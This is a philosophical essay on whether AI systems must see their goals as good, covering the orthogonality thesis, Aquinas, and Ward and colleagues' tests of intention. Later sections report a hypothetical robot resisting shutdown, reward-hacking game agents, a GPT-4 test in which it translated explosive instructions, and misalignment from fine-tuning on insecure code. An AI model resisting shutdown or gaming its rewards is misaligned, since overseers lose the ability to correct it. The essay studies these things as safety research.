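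The principle of charity is necessary because too many interpretations fit the same behaviour. Suppose a system at the steelworks always pulls the lever that makes paperclips. It may want paperclips and know what the lever does, or it may want the steel to rust and wrongly believe that the lever leaves the steel in the yard. Davidson thought that people believe and want what a charitable interpreter would attribute to them. If he is right, charity limits the goals an agent can have, not just the goals we can detect.

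But with a capable machine, charity's demand that we credit an agent with true beliefs conflicts with its demand that we credit the agent with worthwhile goals. To credit a paperclip maximiser with a worthwhile goal, we would have to say that it was badly mistaken about what it was doing. That might be believable if it pulled a single lever, but not if it negotiates for steel, repairs its equipment and finds new ways to make paperclips when the old ones fail. Such success is hard to explain unless most of its beliefs are true, and if they are true, the strange goal is the best explanation of what it does. So the more capable an agent is, the harder charity makes it to explain away a strange goal as a mistake.

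Davidson could reply that when charity breaks down we should stop ascribing beliefs and wants. But one strange goal probably would not cause a breakdown. We would agree with the maximiser about the strength of steel and the price of electricity, and it would want many of the things we want as means, such as energy and reliable machinery. Someone who requires an agent to love the good might answer that this agreement is too shallow, since the machine wants those things only for the sake of paperclips.

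We may also know more about a machine than Davidson's interpreter knows about a stranger. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* describes a gradual shift from programmes that relied on behaviour to ones like Lewis's, which use all the physical facts about a person. Research on AI systems now adds a version that starts from the system's algorithm, computational states and surroundings. With that information, we might find out whether the system at the steelworks represents the lever as leading to paperclips or to rust. We would then need charity much less to choose between the two explanations, though we might still need it to decide what an internal state represents.

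Philosophers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the view that such models only pass on what people have written, as a library does. This view has trouble explaining how a model can introduce a new name for a new thing. The difficulty would disappear if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. A philosopher who thinks that having these attitudes just means behaving in a way they explain well could accept that models have them. On that view, a model has whatever desires best explain its behaviour, and it could want paperclips as easily as anything else unless we add Davidson's requirement about things worth wanting.

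In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions for having representations under several theories. This matters for the exclusion argument because a theory can explain how a state represents paperclips without any claim about whether paperclips are good.

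Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have the right kind. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a language model can't answer Anscombe's question "Why?". It can still produce a desirability characterisation for nearly any goal, because it has learned from people's explanations of what they want. Asked why it wants paperclips, it might mention the beauty of a well-bent wire, but this would not be an answer. If models do have wants, the remark about beauty could be a real answer and still be false, and we would have to check it against what the model does when a less beautiful design yields more paperclips.

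## Whether greater intelligence would correct a mistaken goal

Someone who uses the correction argument can accept that a machine might start out wanting paperclips or conquest for their own sake, and claim only that it would give up the goal once it understood enough.

### Two forms of the argument

Costa gives the Thomist form of the argument in *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind*. Films like *The Terminator* puzzled him because he couldn't see why becoming more intelligent should make a machine want to kill anyone. He blames this idea on voluntarism, which he defines as the theory that the will wants whatever it wants for no reason. He associates that theory with Descartes, Hobbes and Nietzsche, and sides instead with Aquinas, who held that the will follows the intellect.

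Costa also thinks that real intelligence is more than calculation, because it grasps what things are and how reality is ordered, including moral truths. He believes that any healthy person can see that exterminating the human race is evil, so a superior mind could hardly fail to see it. He adds that anyone who disagrees seems to be saying that Hitler's conclusions were rational, even if his premises were false.

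This last step doesn't follow. Someone who says that a brilliant planner could organise a massacre isn't claiming that the massacre would be rational. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, while Costa thinks the word requires more than that. But a machine with that skill could still do what the machines in the films do, even if it lacked what Costa calls intelligence.

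Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual argument that AI threatens human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses, so its conclusion doesn't follow. People who warn that a superintelligence would escape our control imagine a mind like ours but better at everything, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. But they think the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

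Müller and Cannon then try using "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. If the superintelligence has general intelligence, it should be able to do what people do. For example, a person whose parents raised him to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop.

It is hard to see why an AI with only instrumental intelligence would be dangerous. An ordinary chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. A program becomes dangerous when it realises that it would play better with more computing power, and eventually that the safest way to win is to kill everyone. To realise this, it has to step outside the game and ask what else affects its chances. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, and a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They see no reason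 why a machine that could widen its view so far would stop before asking whether winning mattered. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", and they consider the line between these thoughts arbitrary.

Müller and Cannon are cautious in their conclusions. They think that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could still do very great damage, and they admit that they may be wrong. Morari's *Intelligence Entails Ethics* is bolder. It calls the paperclip maximiser a logical contradiction and concludes that the greater danger lies in failing to build superintelligence. Acting on that conclusion would be dangerous if the correction argument has a gap.

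### What the guise-of-the-good thesis leaves out

Suppose that every agent pursues its goals as good in some respect. To conclude that a superintelligence would never exterminate us, we would also need these claims:

1. As an agent becomes more intelligent, it understands better what is good, and not only how to get things done.
2. An agent pursues what it understands to be good.
3. When two goods conflict, an agent pursues the greater one.

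The guise-of-the-good thesis doesn't imply any of these claims. It concerns how a goal looks to the agent who has it, and leaves open whether more intelligent agents have better reasons for seeing their goals as good. Costa bases the first claim on his view that the intellect is a single power that grasps moral truths in the same way as other truths. But people usually discover their mistakes because the mistakes cause trouble. An engineer who is bad at arithmetic will find out when his bridge collapses. An agent that placed no value on human life might never encounter anything that exposed its error. Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't care about his pain on future Tuesdays, has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar, so learning more about either wouldn't help him.

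There is some evidence that intelligence and moral understanding develop together. Dung discusses Peter Railton, who points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may have a common root. If so, engineers might find it hard to remove the ethical ability from a highly intelligent system without damaging its other abilities. In a summary of his paper, Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Both points concern humans, who mostly share the same basic needs and affections, so they are weaker evidence about a mind that began with other motives. Railton claims only that a connection would be likely, so even if he is right, a superintelligence without moral understanding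 remains possible.

The second claim is the converse of the guise-of-the-good thesis. Many people see something good in learning the cello but never take it up, and a machine might likewise come to understand that human life is good and do nothing about it.

The thesis gives the correction argument some support, because it implies that an agent could no longer pursue a goal once it saw nothing good in it. The woman who wears a copper bracelet for her arthritis would presumably take it off if she learned that copper does nothing. But her final goal, relief from pain, would stay the same, because she was wrong only about the means. Understanding would remove a final goal only if the agent discovered that the goal had nothing at all in its favour. On the attitude version of the thesis, even this might not be enough, because something can still appear good to an agent who judges that appearance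 false, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after someone measures them.

The third claim is the hardest to derive from the thesis, which requires only that the agent see some good in what it does. Suppose a system wants to understand how ice sheets collapse and could learn the most by melting one. It may know that the rising sea would drown people on every coast, and even agree that their lives are worth more than the data. But knowledge really is a good, so the system has made no mistake about its goal that better understanding could correct. It resembles the student who watches her favourite series when she believes she ought to study. Aquinas also denies that the will always takes the greater good, since he holds that it can refuse any good except happiness.

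### Judging a goal by the goal itself

Müller and Cannon could answer that, whatever the guise-of-the-good thesis implies, people do reconsider their goals and act on the new ones. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence would have this ability, since it would by definition be better than we are at ethical reasoning, but he doubts that it would often use the ability to change its final goal. If somebody asks a paperclip maximiser whether it would do better to protect ecosystems, it needs a standard to compare the two goals, and its only standard is its present goal. It will therefore judge each goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, and its present goal will nearly always lead to more.

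Dung makes the same point about ethics. A superintelligence might write the best papers in moral philosophy and always know what it morally ought to do. But if all it wants is paperclips, it has no motive to act on that knowledge or to change itself so that it would. Dung accepts that humans often revise their goals, but suggests that our basic drives may be a better comparison for an AI's goals, since nobody reflects on breathing and decides to stop.

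Häggström allows some exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximiser made protecting ecosystems its final goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The maximiser would then change its final goal, but for the sake of paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't look beyond its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a final goal that no insight would change, which is what Lindenfors was questioning.

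Häggström also responds to the list of thoughts that a superior Go program supposedly can't have. He says that the program could consider whether killing all humans has "negative utility", but would conclude that it doesn't. To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, and in this scenario the number of wins stays the same. The program would reject the thought because it is intelligent enough to see that it is false.

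This assumes Hobbes's view of what "good" means. Aquinas would say that the program mistook a question about whether killing everyone is bad for one about whether doing so would make it lose games. If Hobbes is right, nobody can be mistaken about what to want for its own sake, so there is no mistaken final goal for greater intelligence to correct. If Aquinas is right, the program's goal can be mistaken, but the program still needs some motive to care about that.

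Müller and Cannon mention that we often reflect on our goals when they conflict and we have to decide which matters more. This may explain why humans differ from the paperclip maximiser. A man who cares about his career and his children may judge one goal by the other and cut his hours when he notices that his work is making his children unhappy. An agent with only one final goal has no other goal to judge it by. A machine with many goals might revise them much as we do, but only in light of what it already cared about. If the man had never cared about his children, noticing their unhappiness would not have changed his hours.

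*emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis* looks for a limit on how an agent pursues its final goal. It grants that an agent can't work out from facts alone what that goal ought to be, but argues that this point is weak when applied to the means. The Go program might then come to see bribery as a dishonourable way to win. But it would act on this thought only if it cared about honour as well as winning, and wanting to win doesn't guarantee that.

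### Moral truths that motivate

If there were an objective standard of what is worth pursuing, a machine might discover that its goal was bad, much as it might discover an error in a proof. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truths with mathematical ones and concludes that, if moral truths are real in the same sense, humans and AI would have a decent chance of agreeing about them. It adds that a genuine moral agent would adopt the true values whether or not its designers wanted this, and would reject values they imposed on it.

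Häggström names three conditions that would have to hold for greater intelligence to correct a mistaken goal. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and any such agent that knows it must act on it. He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doesn't believe it himself, but admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his argument that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal.

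Dung examines a version of this argument that Häggström published in 2018. If moral realism is true and moral scepticism is false, there are moral truths that we can know, and a superintelligence would know them. If judgement internalism is also true, knowing them would motivate it. The first two assumptions would support the claim that greater intelligence brings moral understanding, and internalism would support the claim that agents pursue what they understand to be good.

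The premises are fairly popular, but most specialists in metaethics probably don't accept the combination. Dung quotes the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. In the same group, 41.18% favoured judgement internalism and 44.80% favoured externalism, which denies that moral judgement must motivate. If the two views were independent, about 27% of the specialists would hold both realism and internalism (0.6535 × 0.4118). The true figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists. The survey didn't ask about scepticism, which Dung says plays only a minor role in current debates.

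Internalism is also a weaker claim than it sounds. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines it as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings "at least a minimal motivation" to act on it. A system that judged that it ought not to melt the ice sheet would have some motive to leave the ice alone, but its desire for knowledge might be much stronger. The paper also distinguishes motivation from intention, since somebody can feel compassion for homeless people without forming a plan to help them. Häggström therefore asks for an internalism on which the agent must *act* on what it knows, but many internalists claim less than that. According to Dung, some claim that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and others allow that something else can defeat the motivation. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal in the relevant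 sense.

Dung grants, for the sake of argument, internalism, the view that moral judgements always motivate. He replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what happens to people who learn enough ethics. An amoralist, such as an ethics professor who gives excellent advice, could understand moral theory perfectly and be completely unmoved by it. Internalists don't usually deny that such people exist, but they say that when the professor calls something wrong, he isn't sincerely judging that it is wrong. R. M. Hare thought that people like this use moral words in inverted commas, to report what others call wrong, while other philosophers think that they don't fully understand the words. Internalism therefore doesn't rule out a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the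 machine didn't make a genuine moral judgement, which Dung remarks "is not comforting".

A defender could object that a superintelligence exceeds us in every domain, including ethics, so a machine that can't make genuine moral judgements isn't a superintelligence. Dung replies that the amoralist's defect is a lack of moral motivation and has nothing to do with his intelligence. Internalists deny that he makes moral judgements because he lacks that motivation. If we also refused to call the machine a superintelligence, it would be just as capable of killing people to make paperclips.

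*Against Coercion* claims only that a genuine moral agent would agree. If being a moral agent includes caring about moral truths, such an agent will of course act on them, but we need a further reason to expect an intelligent machine to be one.

Müller and Cannon also consider moral insight without moral motivation, but doubt that it can save the argument for existential risk. They ask whether such insight is possible, and whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all would be a threat. But a superintelligence without moral motivation could still have other motivations. A paperclip maximiser wants to make paperclips, and that is enough to make it dangerous. Dung gives another reply, based on how engineers train AI systems with rewards, that doesn't depend on what moral judgement is.

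Even if the Tall Order were true, it might not protect us, because, as Häggström points out, objective morality might not favour human survival. Suppose the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on it might convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement. Bostrom once discussed this possibility and suggested keeping the Milky Way for humans and giving up almost everything else. Müller and Cannon concede that some arguments support human extinction as the ethically best outcome, though it might come about without harming anyone. Costa would reject these arguments, since he thinks we can see that exterminating humanity is evil. But his conclusion then depends on a particular view of what is good, which a superior mind would have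 to share.

Some possibilities lie between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Following a suggestion by Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's final goal as a point that may move as the agent reflects. The point could end up almost anywhere according to the orthogonality thesis, but in only one place according to the Tall Order. Perhaps there are a few possible endpoints, and the one an agent reaches depends on where it starts. Reflection would then correct some goals but might carry others to an endpoint that was terrible for us, so the goals engineers first gave a system would still matter a great deal.

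### Why Aquinas thought that angels could sin

Costa's argument faces a difficulty from his own tradition. Aquinas believed that angels have intellects far superior to ours, and that some of them chose evil and became demons. In *The malice of the angels with regard to sin* (New Advent's Question 63), he asks how this was possible and considers an objection close to the correction argument. According to this objection, we desire only what is good or seems good. Angels make no errors, at least before they sin, so only what is truly good seems good to them. Nobody sins by desiring what is truly good, so angels can't sin.

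Aquinas replies that it is possible to sin by desiring something truly good. He distinguishes this from the sin of an adulterer, who knows adultery is wrong in general but is led by passion or habit to see this particular pleasure as good. That kind of sin always involves some error, and angels have no passions to mislead them. But a person can also choose a good thing without regard to the rule that ought to govern it, as when he prays but ignores the order the Church has laid down for prayer. Aquinas says this requires only that the person fail to consider something he ought to consider, not that he be ignorant.

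According to Aquinas, the devil sinned by wanting to reach perfect happiness by his own power instead of receiving it from God. He also wanted to rule over others, and because he wanted to be uniquely excellent, he came to resent the good of human beings. He didn't want to be God's equal, because he knew that was impossible. Happiness is a real good, so his goal didn't rest on a false appearance that a better intellect could have seen through. Passion can't explain his choice either. Costa says that the will follows the intellect when passion doesn't interfere, and passion couldn't interfere in the angels.

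A Thomist might answer that failing to consider something is itself a failure of the intellect, and that a more powerful mind would take more into account. Aquinas's earliest account of the fallen angel gives this answer some support. In his commentary on Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, written in the 1250s and excerpted in *On Fallen Angels*, he explained that a thing may be right to choose in view of one circumstance but not of all, and he was willing to say that the angel made a mistake about what to choose. A few years later, in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, he said that the angel made no error of judgement but neglected the higher good to which its own good should have been subject. The theologian Henri de Lubac follows Aquinas's later treatments in a chapter of *Surnaturel* published in Church Life Journal. He thinks that the substance of Aquinas's view never changed, but that Aquinas had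 to struggle with the problem to the end because he tied the will so closely to the intellect.

However, Aquinas doesn't think that more intelligence would remove the possibility of sin. He holds that every rational creature is able by nature to sin, and that a creature that can't sin has received this through grace. He compares the will to a craftsman engraving wood. If the craftsman's hand were the rule for the work, he could never cut wrongly. Only God's will is its own rule, so every other will can depart from the rule it ought to follow, however clearly the creature thinks. What an agent considers also depends partly on its will, since we can always refrain from thinking about something.

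A better defence for Costa is a limit that Aquinas places on the angels' sin. De Lubac explains that Aquinas argues in *On Evil* that the angels had their full natural perfection from the moment they were created. They could therefore go wrong only about supernatural goods, which they could reach only through God's grace. Costa counts the wrongness of exterminating humanity as part of the natural moral law, so he could say that a mind like an angel's would be reliable about that, even if it might go wrong about other things.

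But on Aquinas's own account, the devil first chose the wrong way to seek happiness, then came to resent human beings because our good seemed to stand in the way of his. A superior mind might similarly understand every natural good and still become our enemy because of something it wanted for itself.

Aquinas also held that the demons, who are fallen angels, will never repent. In his view, an angel grasps what it understands once and for all, whereas a human being reasons from one consideration to another and so can think again. Müller and Cannon take our ability to revise our goals as a sign of what a greater intelligence could do, but Aquinas thought we can change our minds because our intellects are weaker than an angel's.

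## Whether AI systems are agents in the sense the thesis needs

The exclusion and correction arguments both depend on an advanced AI system being an agent of the kind the guise-of-the-good thesis describes. Having goals isn't enough, because animals and small children often pursue things without judging them good. Aquinas's sheep runs from the wolf with no idea of goodness, and Raz sets aside animals without concepts. If an AI system is more like a sheep than a person in this respect, the thesis may imply nothing about its goals.

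### Animals and small children

*Goodness and Desire* (Boyle and Lavin 2010) explains the difference by building on Aquinas's three grades of appetite. A cat perceives particular things that are good for it, but not *that* they are good for it. A human can also think about how to get good things, how to fit different goods into one life, and what it is for something to be good at all. Tenenbaum's handbook chapter, *The Guise of the Good*, quotes Boyle and Lavin's conclusion that a rational agent's capacity to act is "a capacity to pursue what it takes to be good".

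On this view, the thesis is a special case of the claim that everything that acts pursues its good. A being that can think does so by thinking of things as good. Boyle and Lavin accept that people sometimes want things in which, on reflection, they see nothing good. They claim only that we can't say what is perverse about such desires without mentioning our capacity to see things as good.

Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, requires less. Her example is Gloria, a toddler who hardly speaks and may not have the concept of good, but who plainly wants many things. Hawkins suggests that an object and a response, such as juice and drinking, can feel to Gloria as if they fit together. She compares this to how infants perceive objects. They seem surprised when one solid thing appears to pass through another, though they may not yet have the concept of a physical object.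 If a parent drinks some juice and calls it good, Gloria learns a word for a fit she already feels. When the parent then says that broccoli, which Gloria doesn't like, is good, she starts to learn that there can be reasons she doesn't feel.

Hawkins excludes newborns because they don't yet perceive separate objects that they could want. But Tenenbaum, according to a review of his *Appearances of the Good*, holds that things can appear good to animals and infants, whom he calls "natural agents".

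Being much cleverer than a toddler may not be enough for a machine to qualify under these proposals. Hawkins's account relies on affect, the capacity that underlies our emotions. She holds that an evaluative impression is about something partly because of how it feels. On her account, a machine that felt nothing would have no such impressions, however well it could tell juice from broccoli. Shaw (2020) argues in *Desire and What it's Rational to Do* that basic desires make us responsive to our reasons because that is their biological function. One could argue that training gives a machine's internal states similar functions, but this would depend on how the machine came about, not on how intelligent it is.

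### Having a goal of one's own

A philosopher writing in Public Discourse (2024) argues that a language model "simply has no purposes of its own". The writer points out that artefacts and institutions have purposes without pursuing them, as a saucepan is for cooking but isn't trying to cook. On the writer's reading of Aquinas, every mind has a will, and a being with a will sets its own goals and orders them by what it thinks good overall. The writer holds that a language model only recombines what people have written, so its output is no more speech than an echo in a cave is.

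This contrast between people and models is less sharp than it looks, because Aquinas thinks people don't choose their final end either. They can't help wanting happiness. The comparison with institutions also doesn't make AI systems seem harmless, since a tax office collects taxes without having desires. The writer concludes that the problem is a largely deregulated industry, not "alignment" (the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals). That doesn't follow, because a system with no purposes of its own might still steer towards an outcome that nobody in the industry intended.

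Boyle and Lavin offer a more precise test for having a goal. Rising smoke will reach the ceiling if nothing interferes, but it isn't trying to get there. A cat stalking a bird is different because the stalking explains the smaller things the cat does, such as crouching. Boyle and Lavin consider the objection that a dryer may also be shaking because it is running its spin cycle. They reply that the shaking is neither a part of completing the cycle nor a means to it.

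A chess program comes closer to being an agent than the dryer does, because it gives up a rook as a means to attacking the king. But Boyle and Lavin have a further requirement, which comes from asking how a future result can explain what is happening now. The cat may never catch the bird, so the catch itself can't explain the crouching. Their answer is that the cat belongs to a kind whose powers sustain one another. Hunting feeds the cat, food helps its wounds heal, and a healthy cat can hunt again. This system also determines what is good for cats, so a cat that can't hunt is doing badly whatever anybody wants from it.

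A chess program's moves don't keep it running, and someone else pays for its electricity, so on Boyle and Lavin's account it probably has no goals of its own. A machine that repaired its own hardware, earned the money for its power and made copies of itself would come much closer to having them. Bostrom expects nearly any final goal to give a capable AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources, so the machines that worry him might be of this kind. But what was good for such a machine would depend on what kept machines like it going, and it need not include what is good for us, just as what is good for cats doesn't depend on what is good for mice. So on this account, the thesis either doesn't apply to a machine or applies without requiring the machine to aim at our good.

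Boyle and Lavin think that most opposition to the thesis comes from the causal theory of action. On this theory, I raise my arm intentionally if the right mental states cause it to rise, and there is no obvious reason why those states should include a thought that raising it is good. They object that the theory is circular. One of the causes must be my desire to do something, such as go to the shop. If a strong wind blew me there, I would not have done what I wanted. So what I want is already an action, and we can't use my desire to explain what an action is.

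This dispute is a problem for anyone who hopes the thesis will limit an AI's goals. On the causal theory, a machine can fairly easily be an agent, since it only needs states that represent outcomes and cause suitable behaviour. But the causal theory also removes Boyle and Lavin's reason for thinking that every agent sees some good in what it does. Their own theory supplies that reason but makes it hard for a machine to be an agent. Tenenbaum's parallel with belief might do better, because a machine that takes things to be true could perhaps also take things to be good. But his notion of the good is formal and excludes almost no goals.

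### Goals and intentions without any view of the good

Dung uses a much less demanding notion of a goal, on which saying that a system has a goal describes a pattern in its behaviour. He argues that the same notion applies to present AI systems and to the more powerful ones that people imagine. According to Patrick Butlin, systems that learn only by supervision, meaning from examples with the right answers attached, cannot have goals. Dung notes that his reasoning might not apply to such systems if Butlin is right, but points out that commercial language models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

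*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention mathematically. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be as good for it as the one it chose, were that other action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance is worth 100 to Bob and the fire costs him 20. The table shows how good each action would be for him.

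| | Bob burns the garage | Bob leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 80 | 0 |
| The insurance pays out either way | 80 | 100 |
| Alice's car is destroyed either way | 80 | 0 |

If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would do better to leave the garage alone, so he intended to collect the insurance. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still do better to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. The general definition says that an agent following a plan *p* intends a set of outcomes *Y* if there is an alternative plan *q* such that

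expected utility of *p* ≤ expected utility of *q* with *Y* fixed as it would be under *p*.

The definition requires that no smaller set of outcomes passes this test. It uses sets because an agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, but she would keep her money if she could achieve only one of these.

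Raz thinks that Ignatius, who blows up an airliner to destroy some documents, kills the passengers intentionally. On Ward and colleagues' definition, the passengers' deaths are a side effect he doesn't intend. The two views are compatible, because Ward and colleagues are defining the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from acting intentionally.

They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. This resembles a proof of the guise-of-the-good thesis for artificial agents, since whatever such an agent intends must make some difference to how good things are for it. But the result holds for every utility function, so it supports only the formal reading of "good", under which the thesis is as true of a paperclip maximiser as of a doctor. In another of their examples, a robot that fetches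 coffee intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, but the definition of intention doesn't require the robot to see anything good about coffee.

We usually don't know an AI system's utility function, so Ward and colleagues add a version based on behaviour, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. The two versions agree if the system always does what is best for it after such a change and changes its plan only when it gains by doing so.

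They apply this test to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In the normal game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on these levels, it ignored the coin and went on to the end. By this test, it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

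Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, by telling it to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana first, GPT-4 agreed that it was a great choice and didn't hint, but when the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. We would expect this if GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana".

Another result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user mentioned it, or that the remark made it give more weight to avoiding harm. They add that it is unclear how far language models fit their definition.

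We can use these tests to find out which outcomes a system is steering towards, and that matters a great deal for safety. But a system could pass them all without seeing any good in those outcomes, or even having a view of what is good. So if an AI system counts as an agent only because it passes such tests, we can't infer that the guise-of-the-good thesis applies to it.

### Enoch's shmagent

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch criticises philosophers who try to derive standards for action from an aim that every agent must have. Suppose Velleman tells a woman that she can't be an agent unless she aims at self-understanding. She can reply that she is happy to be a shmagent, a being that lacks this aim but otherwise resembles an agent. She won't perform "actions" in Velleman's sense, but she will still get up, go to work and finish what she starts, so it isn't clear why she should mind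 not being an agent.

Luca Ferrero replies that agency is inescapable, because a person who asks whether to be an agent is already deliberating, which is what agents do. This may be a good reply to the woman, but it is less convincing for a machine, which need not ask the question or care about the answer.

Tenenbaum mentions the exchange in a note to his handbook chapter. He thinks that Enoch's objection, if it works, counts against any view on which acting intentionally requires a *substantive* aim, such as self-knowledge. The distinction between substantive and formal aims also matters for AI. On the formal reading of "good", a machine that pursues anything can hardly avoid seeing something as good, but on Anscombe's reading we can describe a machine that sees nothing as good.

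Suppose a machine runs a mining company. It surveys sites, hires contractors and changes its plans when a tunnel floods, but nothing in it amounts to seeing anything as good in Anscombe's sense. If the thesis is true on her reading, this machine never acts intentionally and has no final goal in the thesis's sense, but it still digs the mine and deprives the villages downstream of their water.

The defenders' comparison with "water is H2O" shows how little the thesis would protect us. If water is H2O, then no other liquid is water, but other liquids may still exist and be dangerous. Similarly, the thesis may show that a machine that sees nothing as good is not an agent, but it doesn't rule out building such a machine or limit what the machine could do.

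Whether we call the machine an agent may still matter in other ways. If it isn't one, it would be odd to blame it and pointless to try to persuade it that its project was bad. We should look instead at the people who built it or left it running. The correction argument wouldn't apply either, because a machine that never saw its goal as good can't have been wrong to see it that way.

### Whether planning needs evaluation

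The best answer to Enoch is that a highly capable shmagent could not exist. He assumes that a being could lack the aim and be just as effective. A dishwasher can run its programme without comparing anything, but the mining machine will meet situations nobody foresaw. If its tunnel floods, for example, it may have to choose between waiting, risking its pumps and digging somewhere else. It can't have a separate rule for every such case, so it has to work out what matters and how much. If Raz is right that weighing options involves judging their value, any machine that plans well in an open-ended world has to make such judgements, and the thesis covers it.

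Some support for this comes from psychology. Carruthers, in *On Valence*, reports a growing view that valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of our feelings, is the common currency of all intuitive decision-making in humans and other animals. He argues that valence represents how good or bad things are for a creature's biological success. If animals need a common currency to compare food with danger, machines that face similar choices may need one too. But this is evidence about how animals evolved to make these comparisons, and engineers may find other ways.

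Dung also leaves open whether every goal is compatible with general ability. To undermine the orthogonality thesis, he says, one would have to show that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Engineers can use almost any reward to make a system excellent at a narrow task. He doesn't know whether the same is true of making a system that solves a wide range of complex real-world problems. If it isn't, aiming for general ability would limit which rewards engineers could use, and so indirectly which goals the system could have.

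The difficulty is how much a system must evaluate to plan. The mining machine has to compare waiting, risking its pumps and digging elsewhere, and it could do this by estimating how much ore each choice would yield. If Raz is right, the machine judges value when it does this, and the thesis applies to it. But it judges everything by the amount of ore, so the thesis doesn't rule out its goal. Limiting its goals would require the much stronger claim that no system could plan well unless it valued certain things for their own sake.

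A planning agent might plausibly come to value knowledge. In an unfamiliar world, it often has to investigate things before it knows how they will be useful, so a system that enjoyed finding things out, or had some equivalent of enjoyment, might learn faster than one that didn't. Training might therefore tend to produce curious machines. But an agent that values knowledge can still do terrible things to get it. To protect us, planning would have to require a concern for what is good for other beings. A machine that deals with people needs to know what they care about, but it could use that knowledge against them, as a swindler does.

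## What trained AI systems show about goals and evaluation

Researchers have trained many systems whose behaviour bears on whether a goal can be independent of any view of what is good. They mostly wanted to know how training goes wrong, and none set out to test the guise-of-the-good thesis. It is doubtful whether their systems have goals in the sense the thesis needs, but the results are still the best evidence we have about how goal-like behaviour arises in machines.

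### Rewards without a point

Dung thinks something like the orthogonality thesis already holds for reinforcement learning systems, because engineers can train them on almost any reward. Even a large model capable of very sophisticated processing can learn to maximise something as simple as points in a video game.

The clearest cases are systems whose engineers rewarded the wrong thing by mistake. Game-playing systems often learn to collect points without playing the game as intended, and Dung mentions some that end up moving in circles indefinitely. If such a system could answer Anscombe's question "Why?", it could mention only the points and could not say what is desirable about them.

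Dung infers that the reward determines the system's final goal, in his undemanding sense of "goal". The CoinRun agent makes this doubtful, because it learned to run to the end of the level although its designers wanted it to get the coin. But this doesn't undermine his main point, since an agent that runs past the coin is no more sensible than one that goes in circles.

Dung adds that the reward must not be too sparse. The web page of *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis* gives the example of Minecraft, where training fails in practice if an agent is rewarded only for beating the game. An agent also rewarded for exploring and finding resources is much more likely to win, but it then pursues things its designers wanted only as means. So ability may put some limit on goals, and Dung leaves that possibility open. But Bostrom expects almost any capable agent to explore and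 gather resources, and neither involves concern for other people.

### Models trained on insecure code

Language models learn from human writing before they learn from rewards, and their conduct and evaluation seem more closely connected. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models that OpenAI had already trained to be helpful, meaning they trained them further on a narrow set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a Python program, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention it (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

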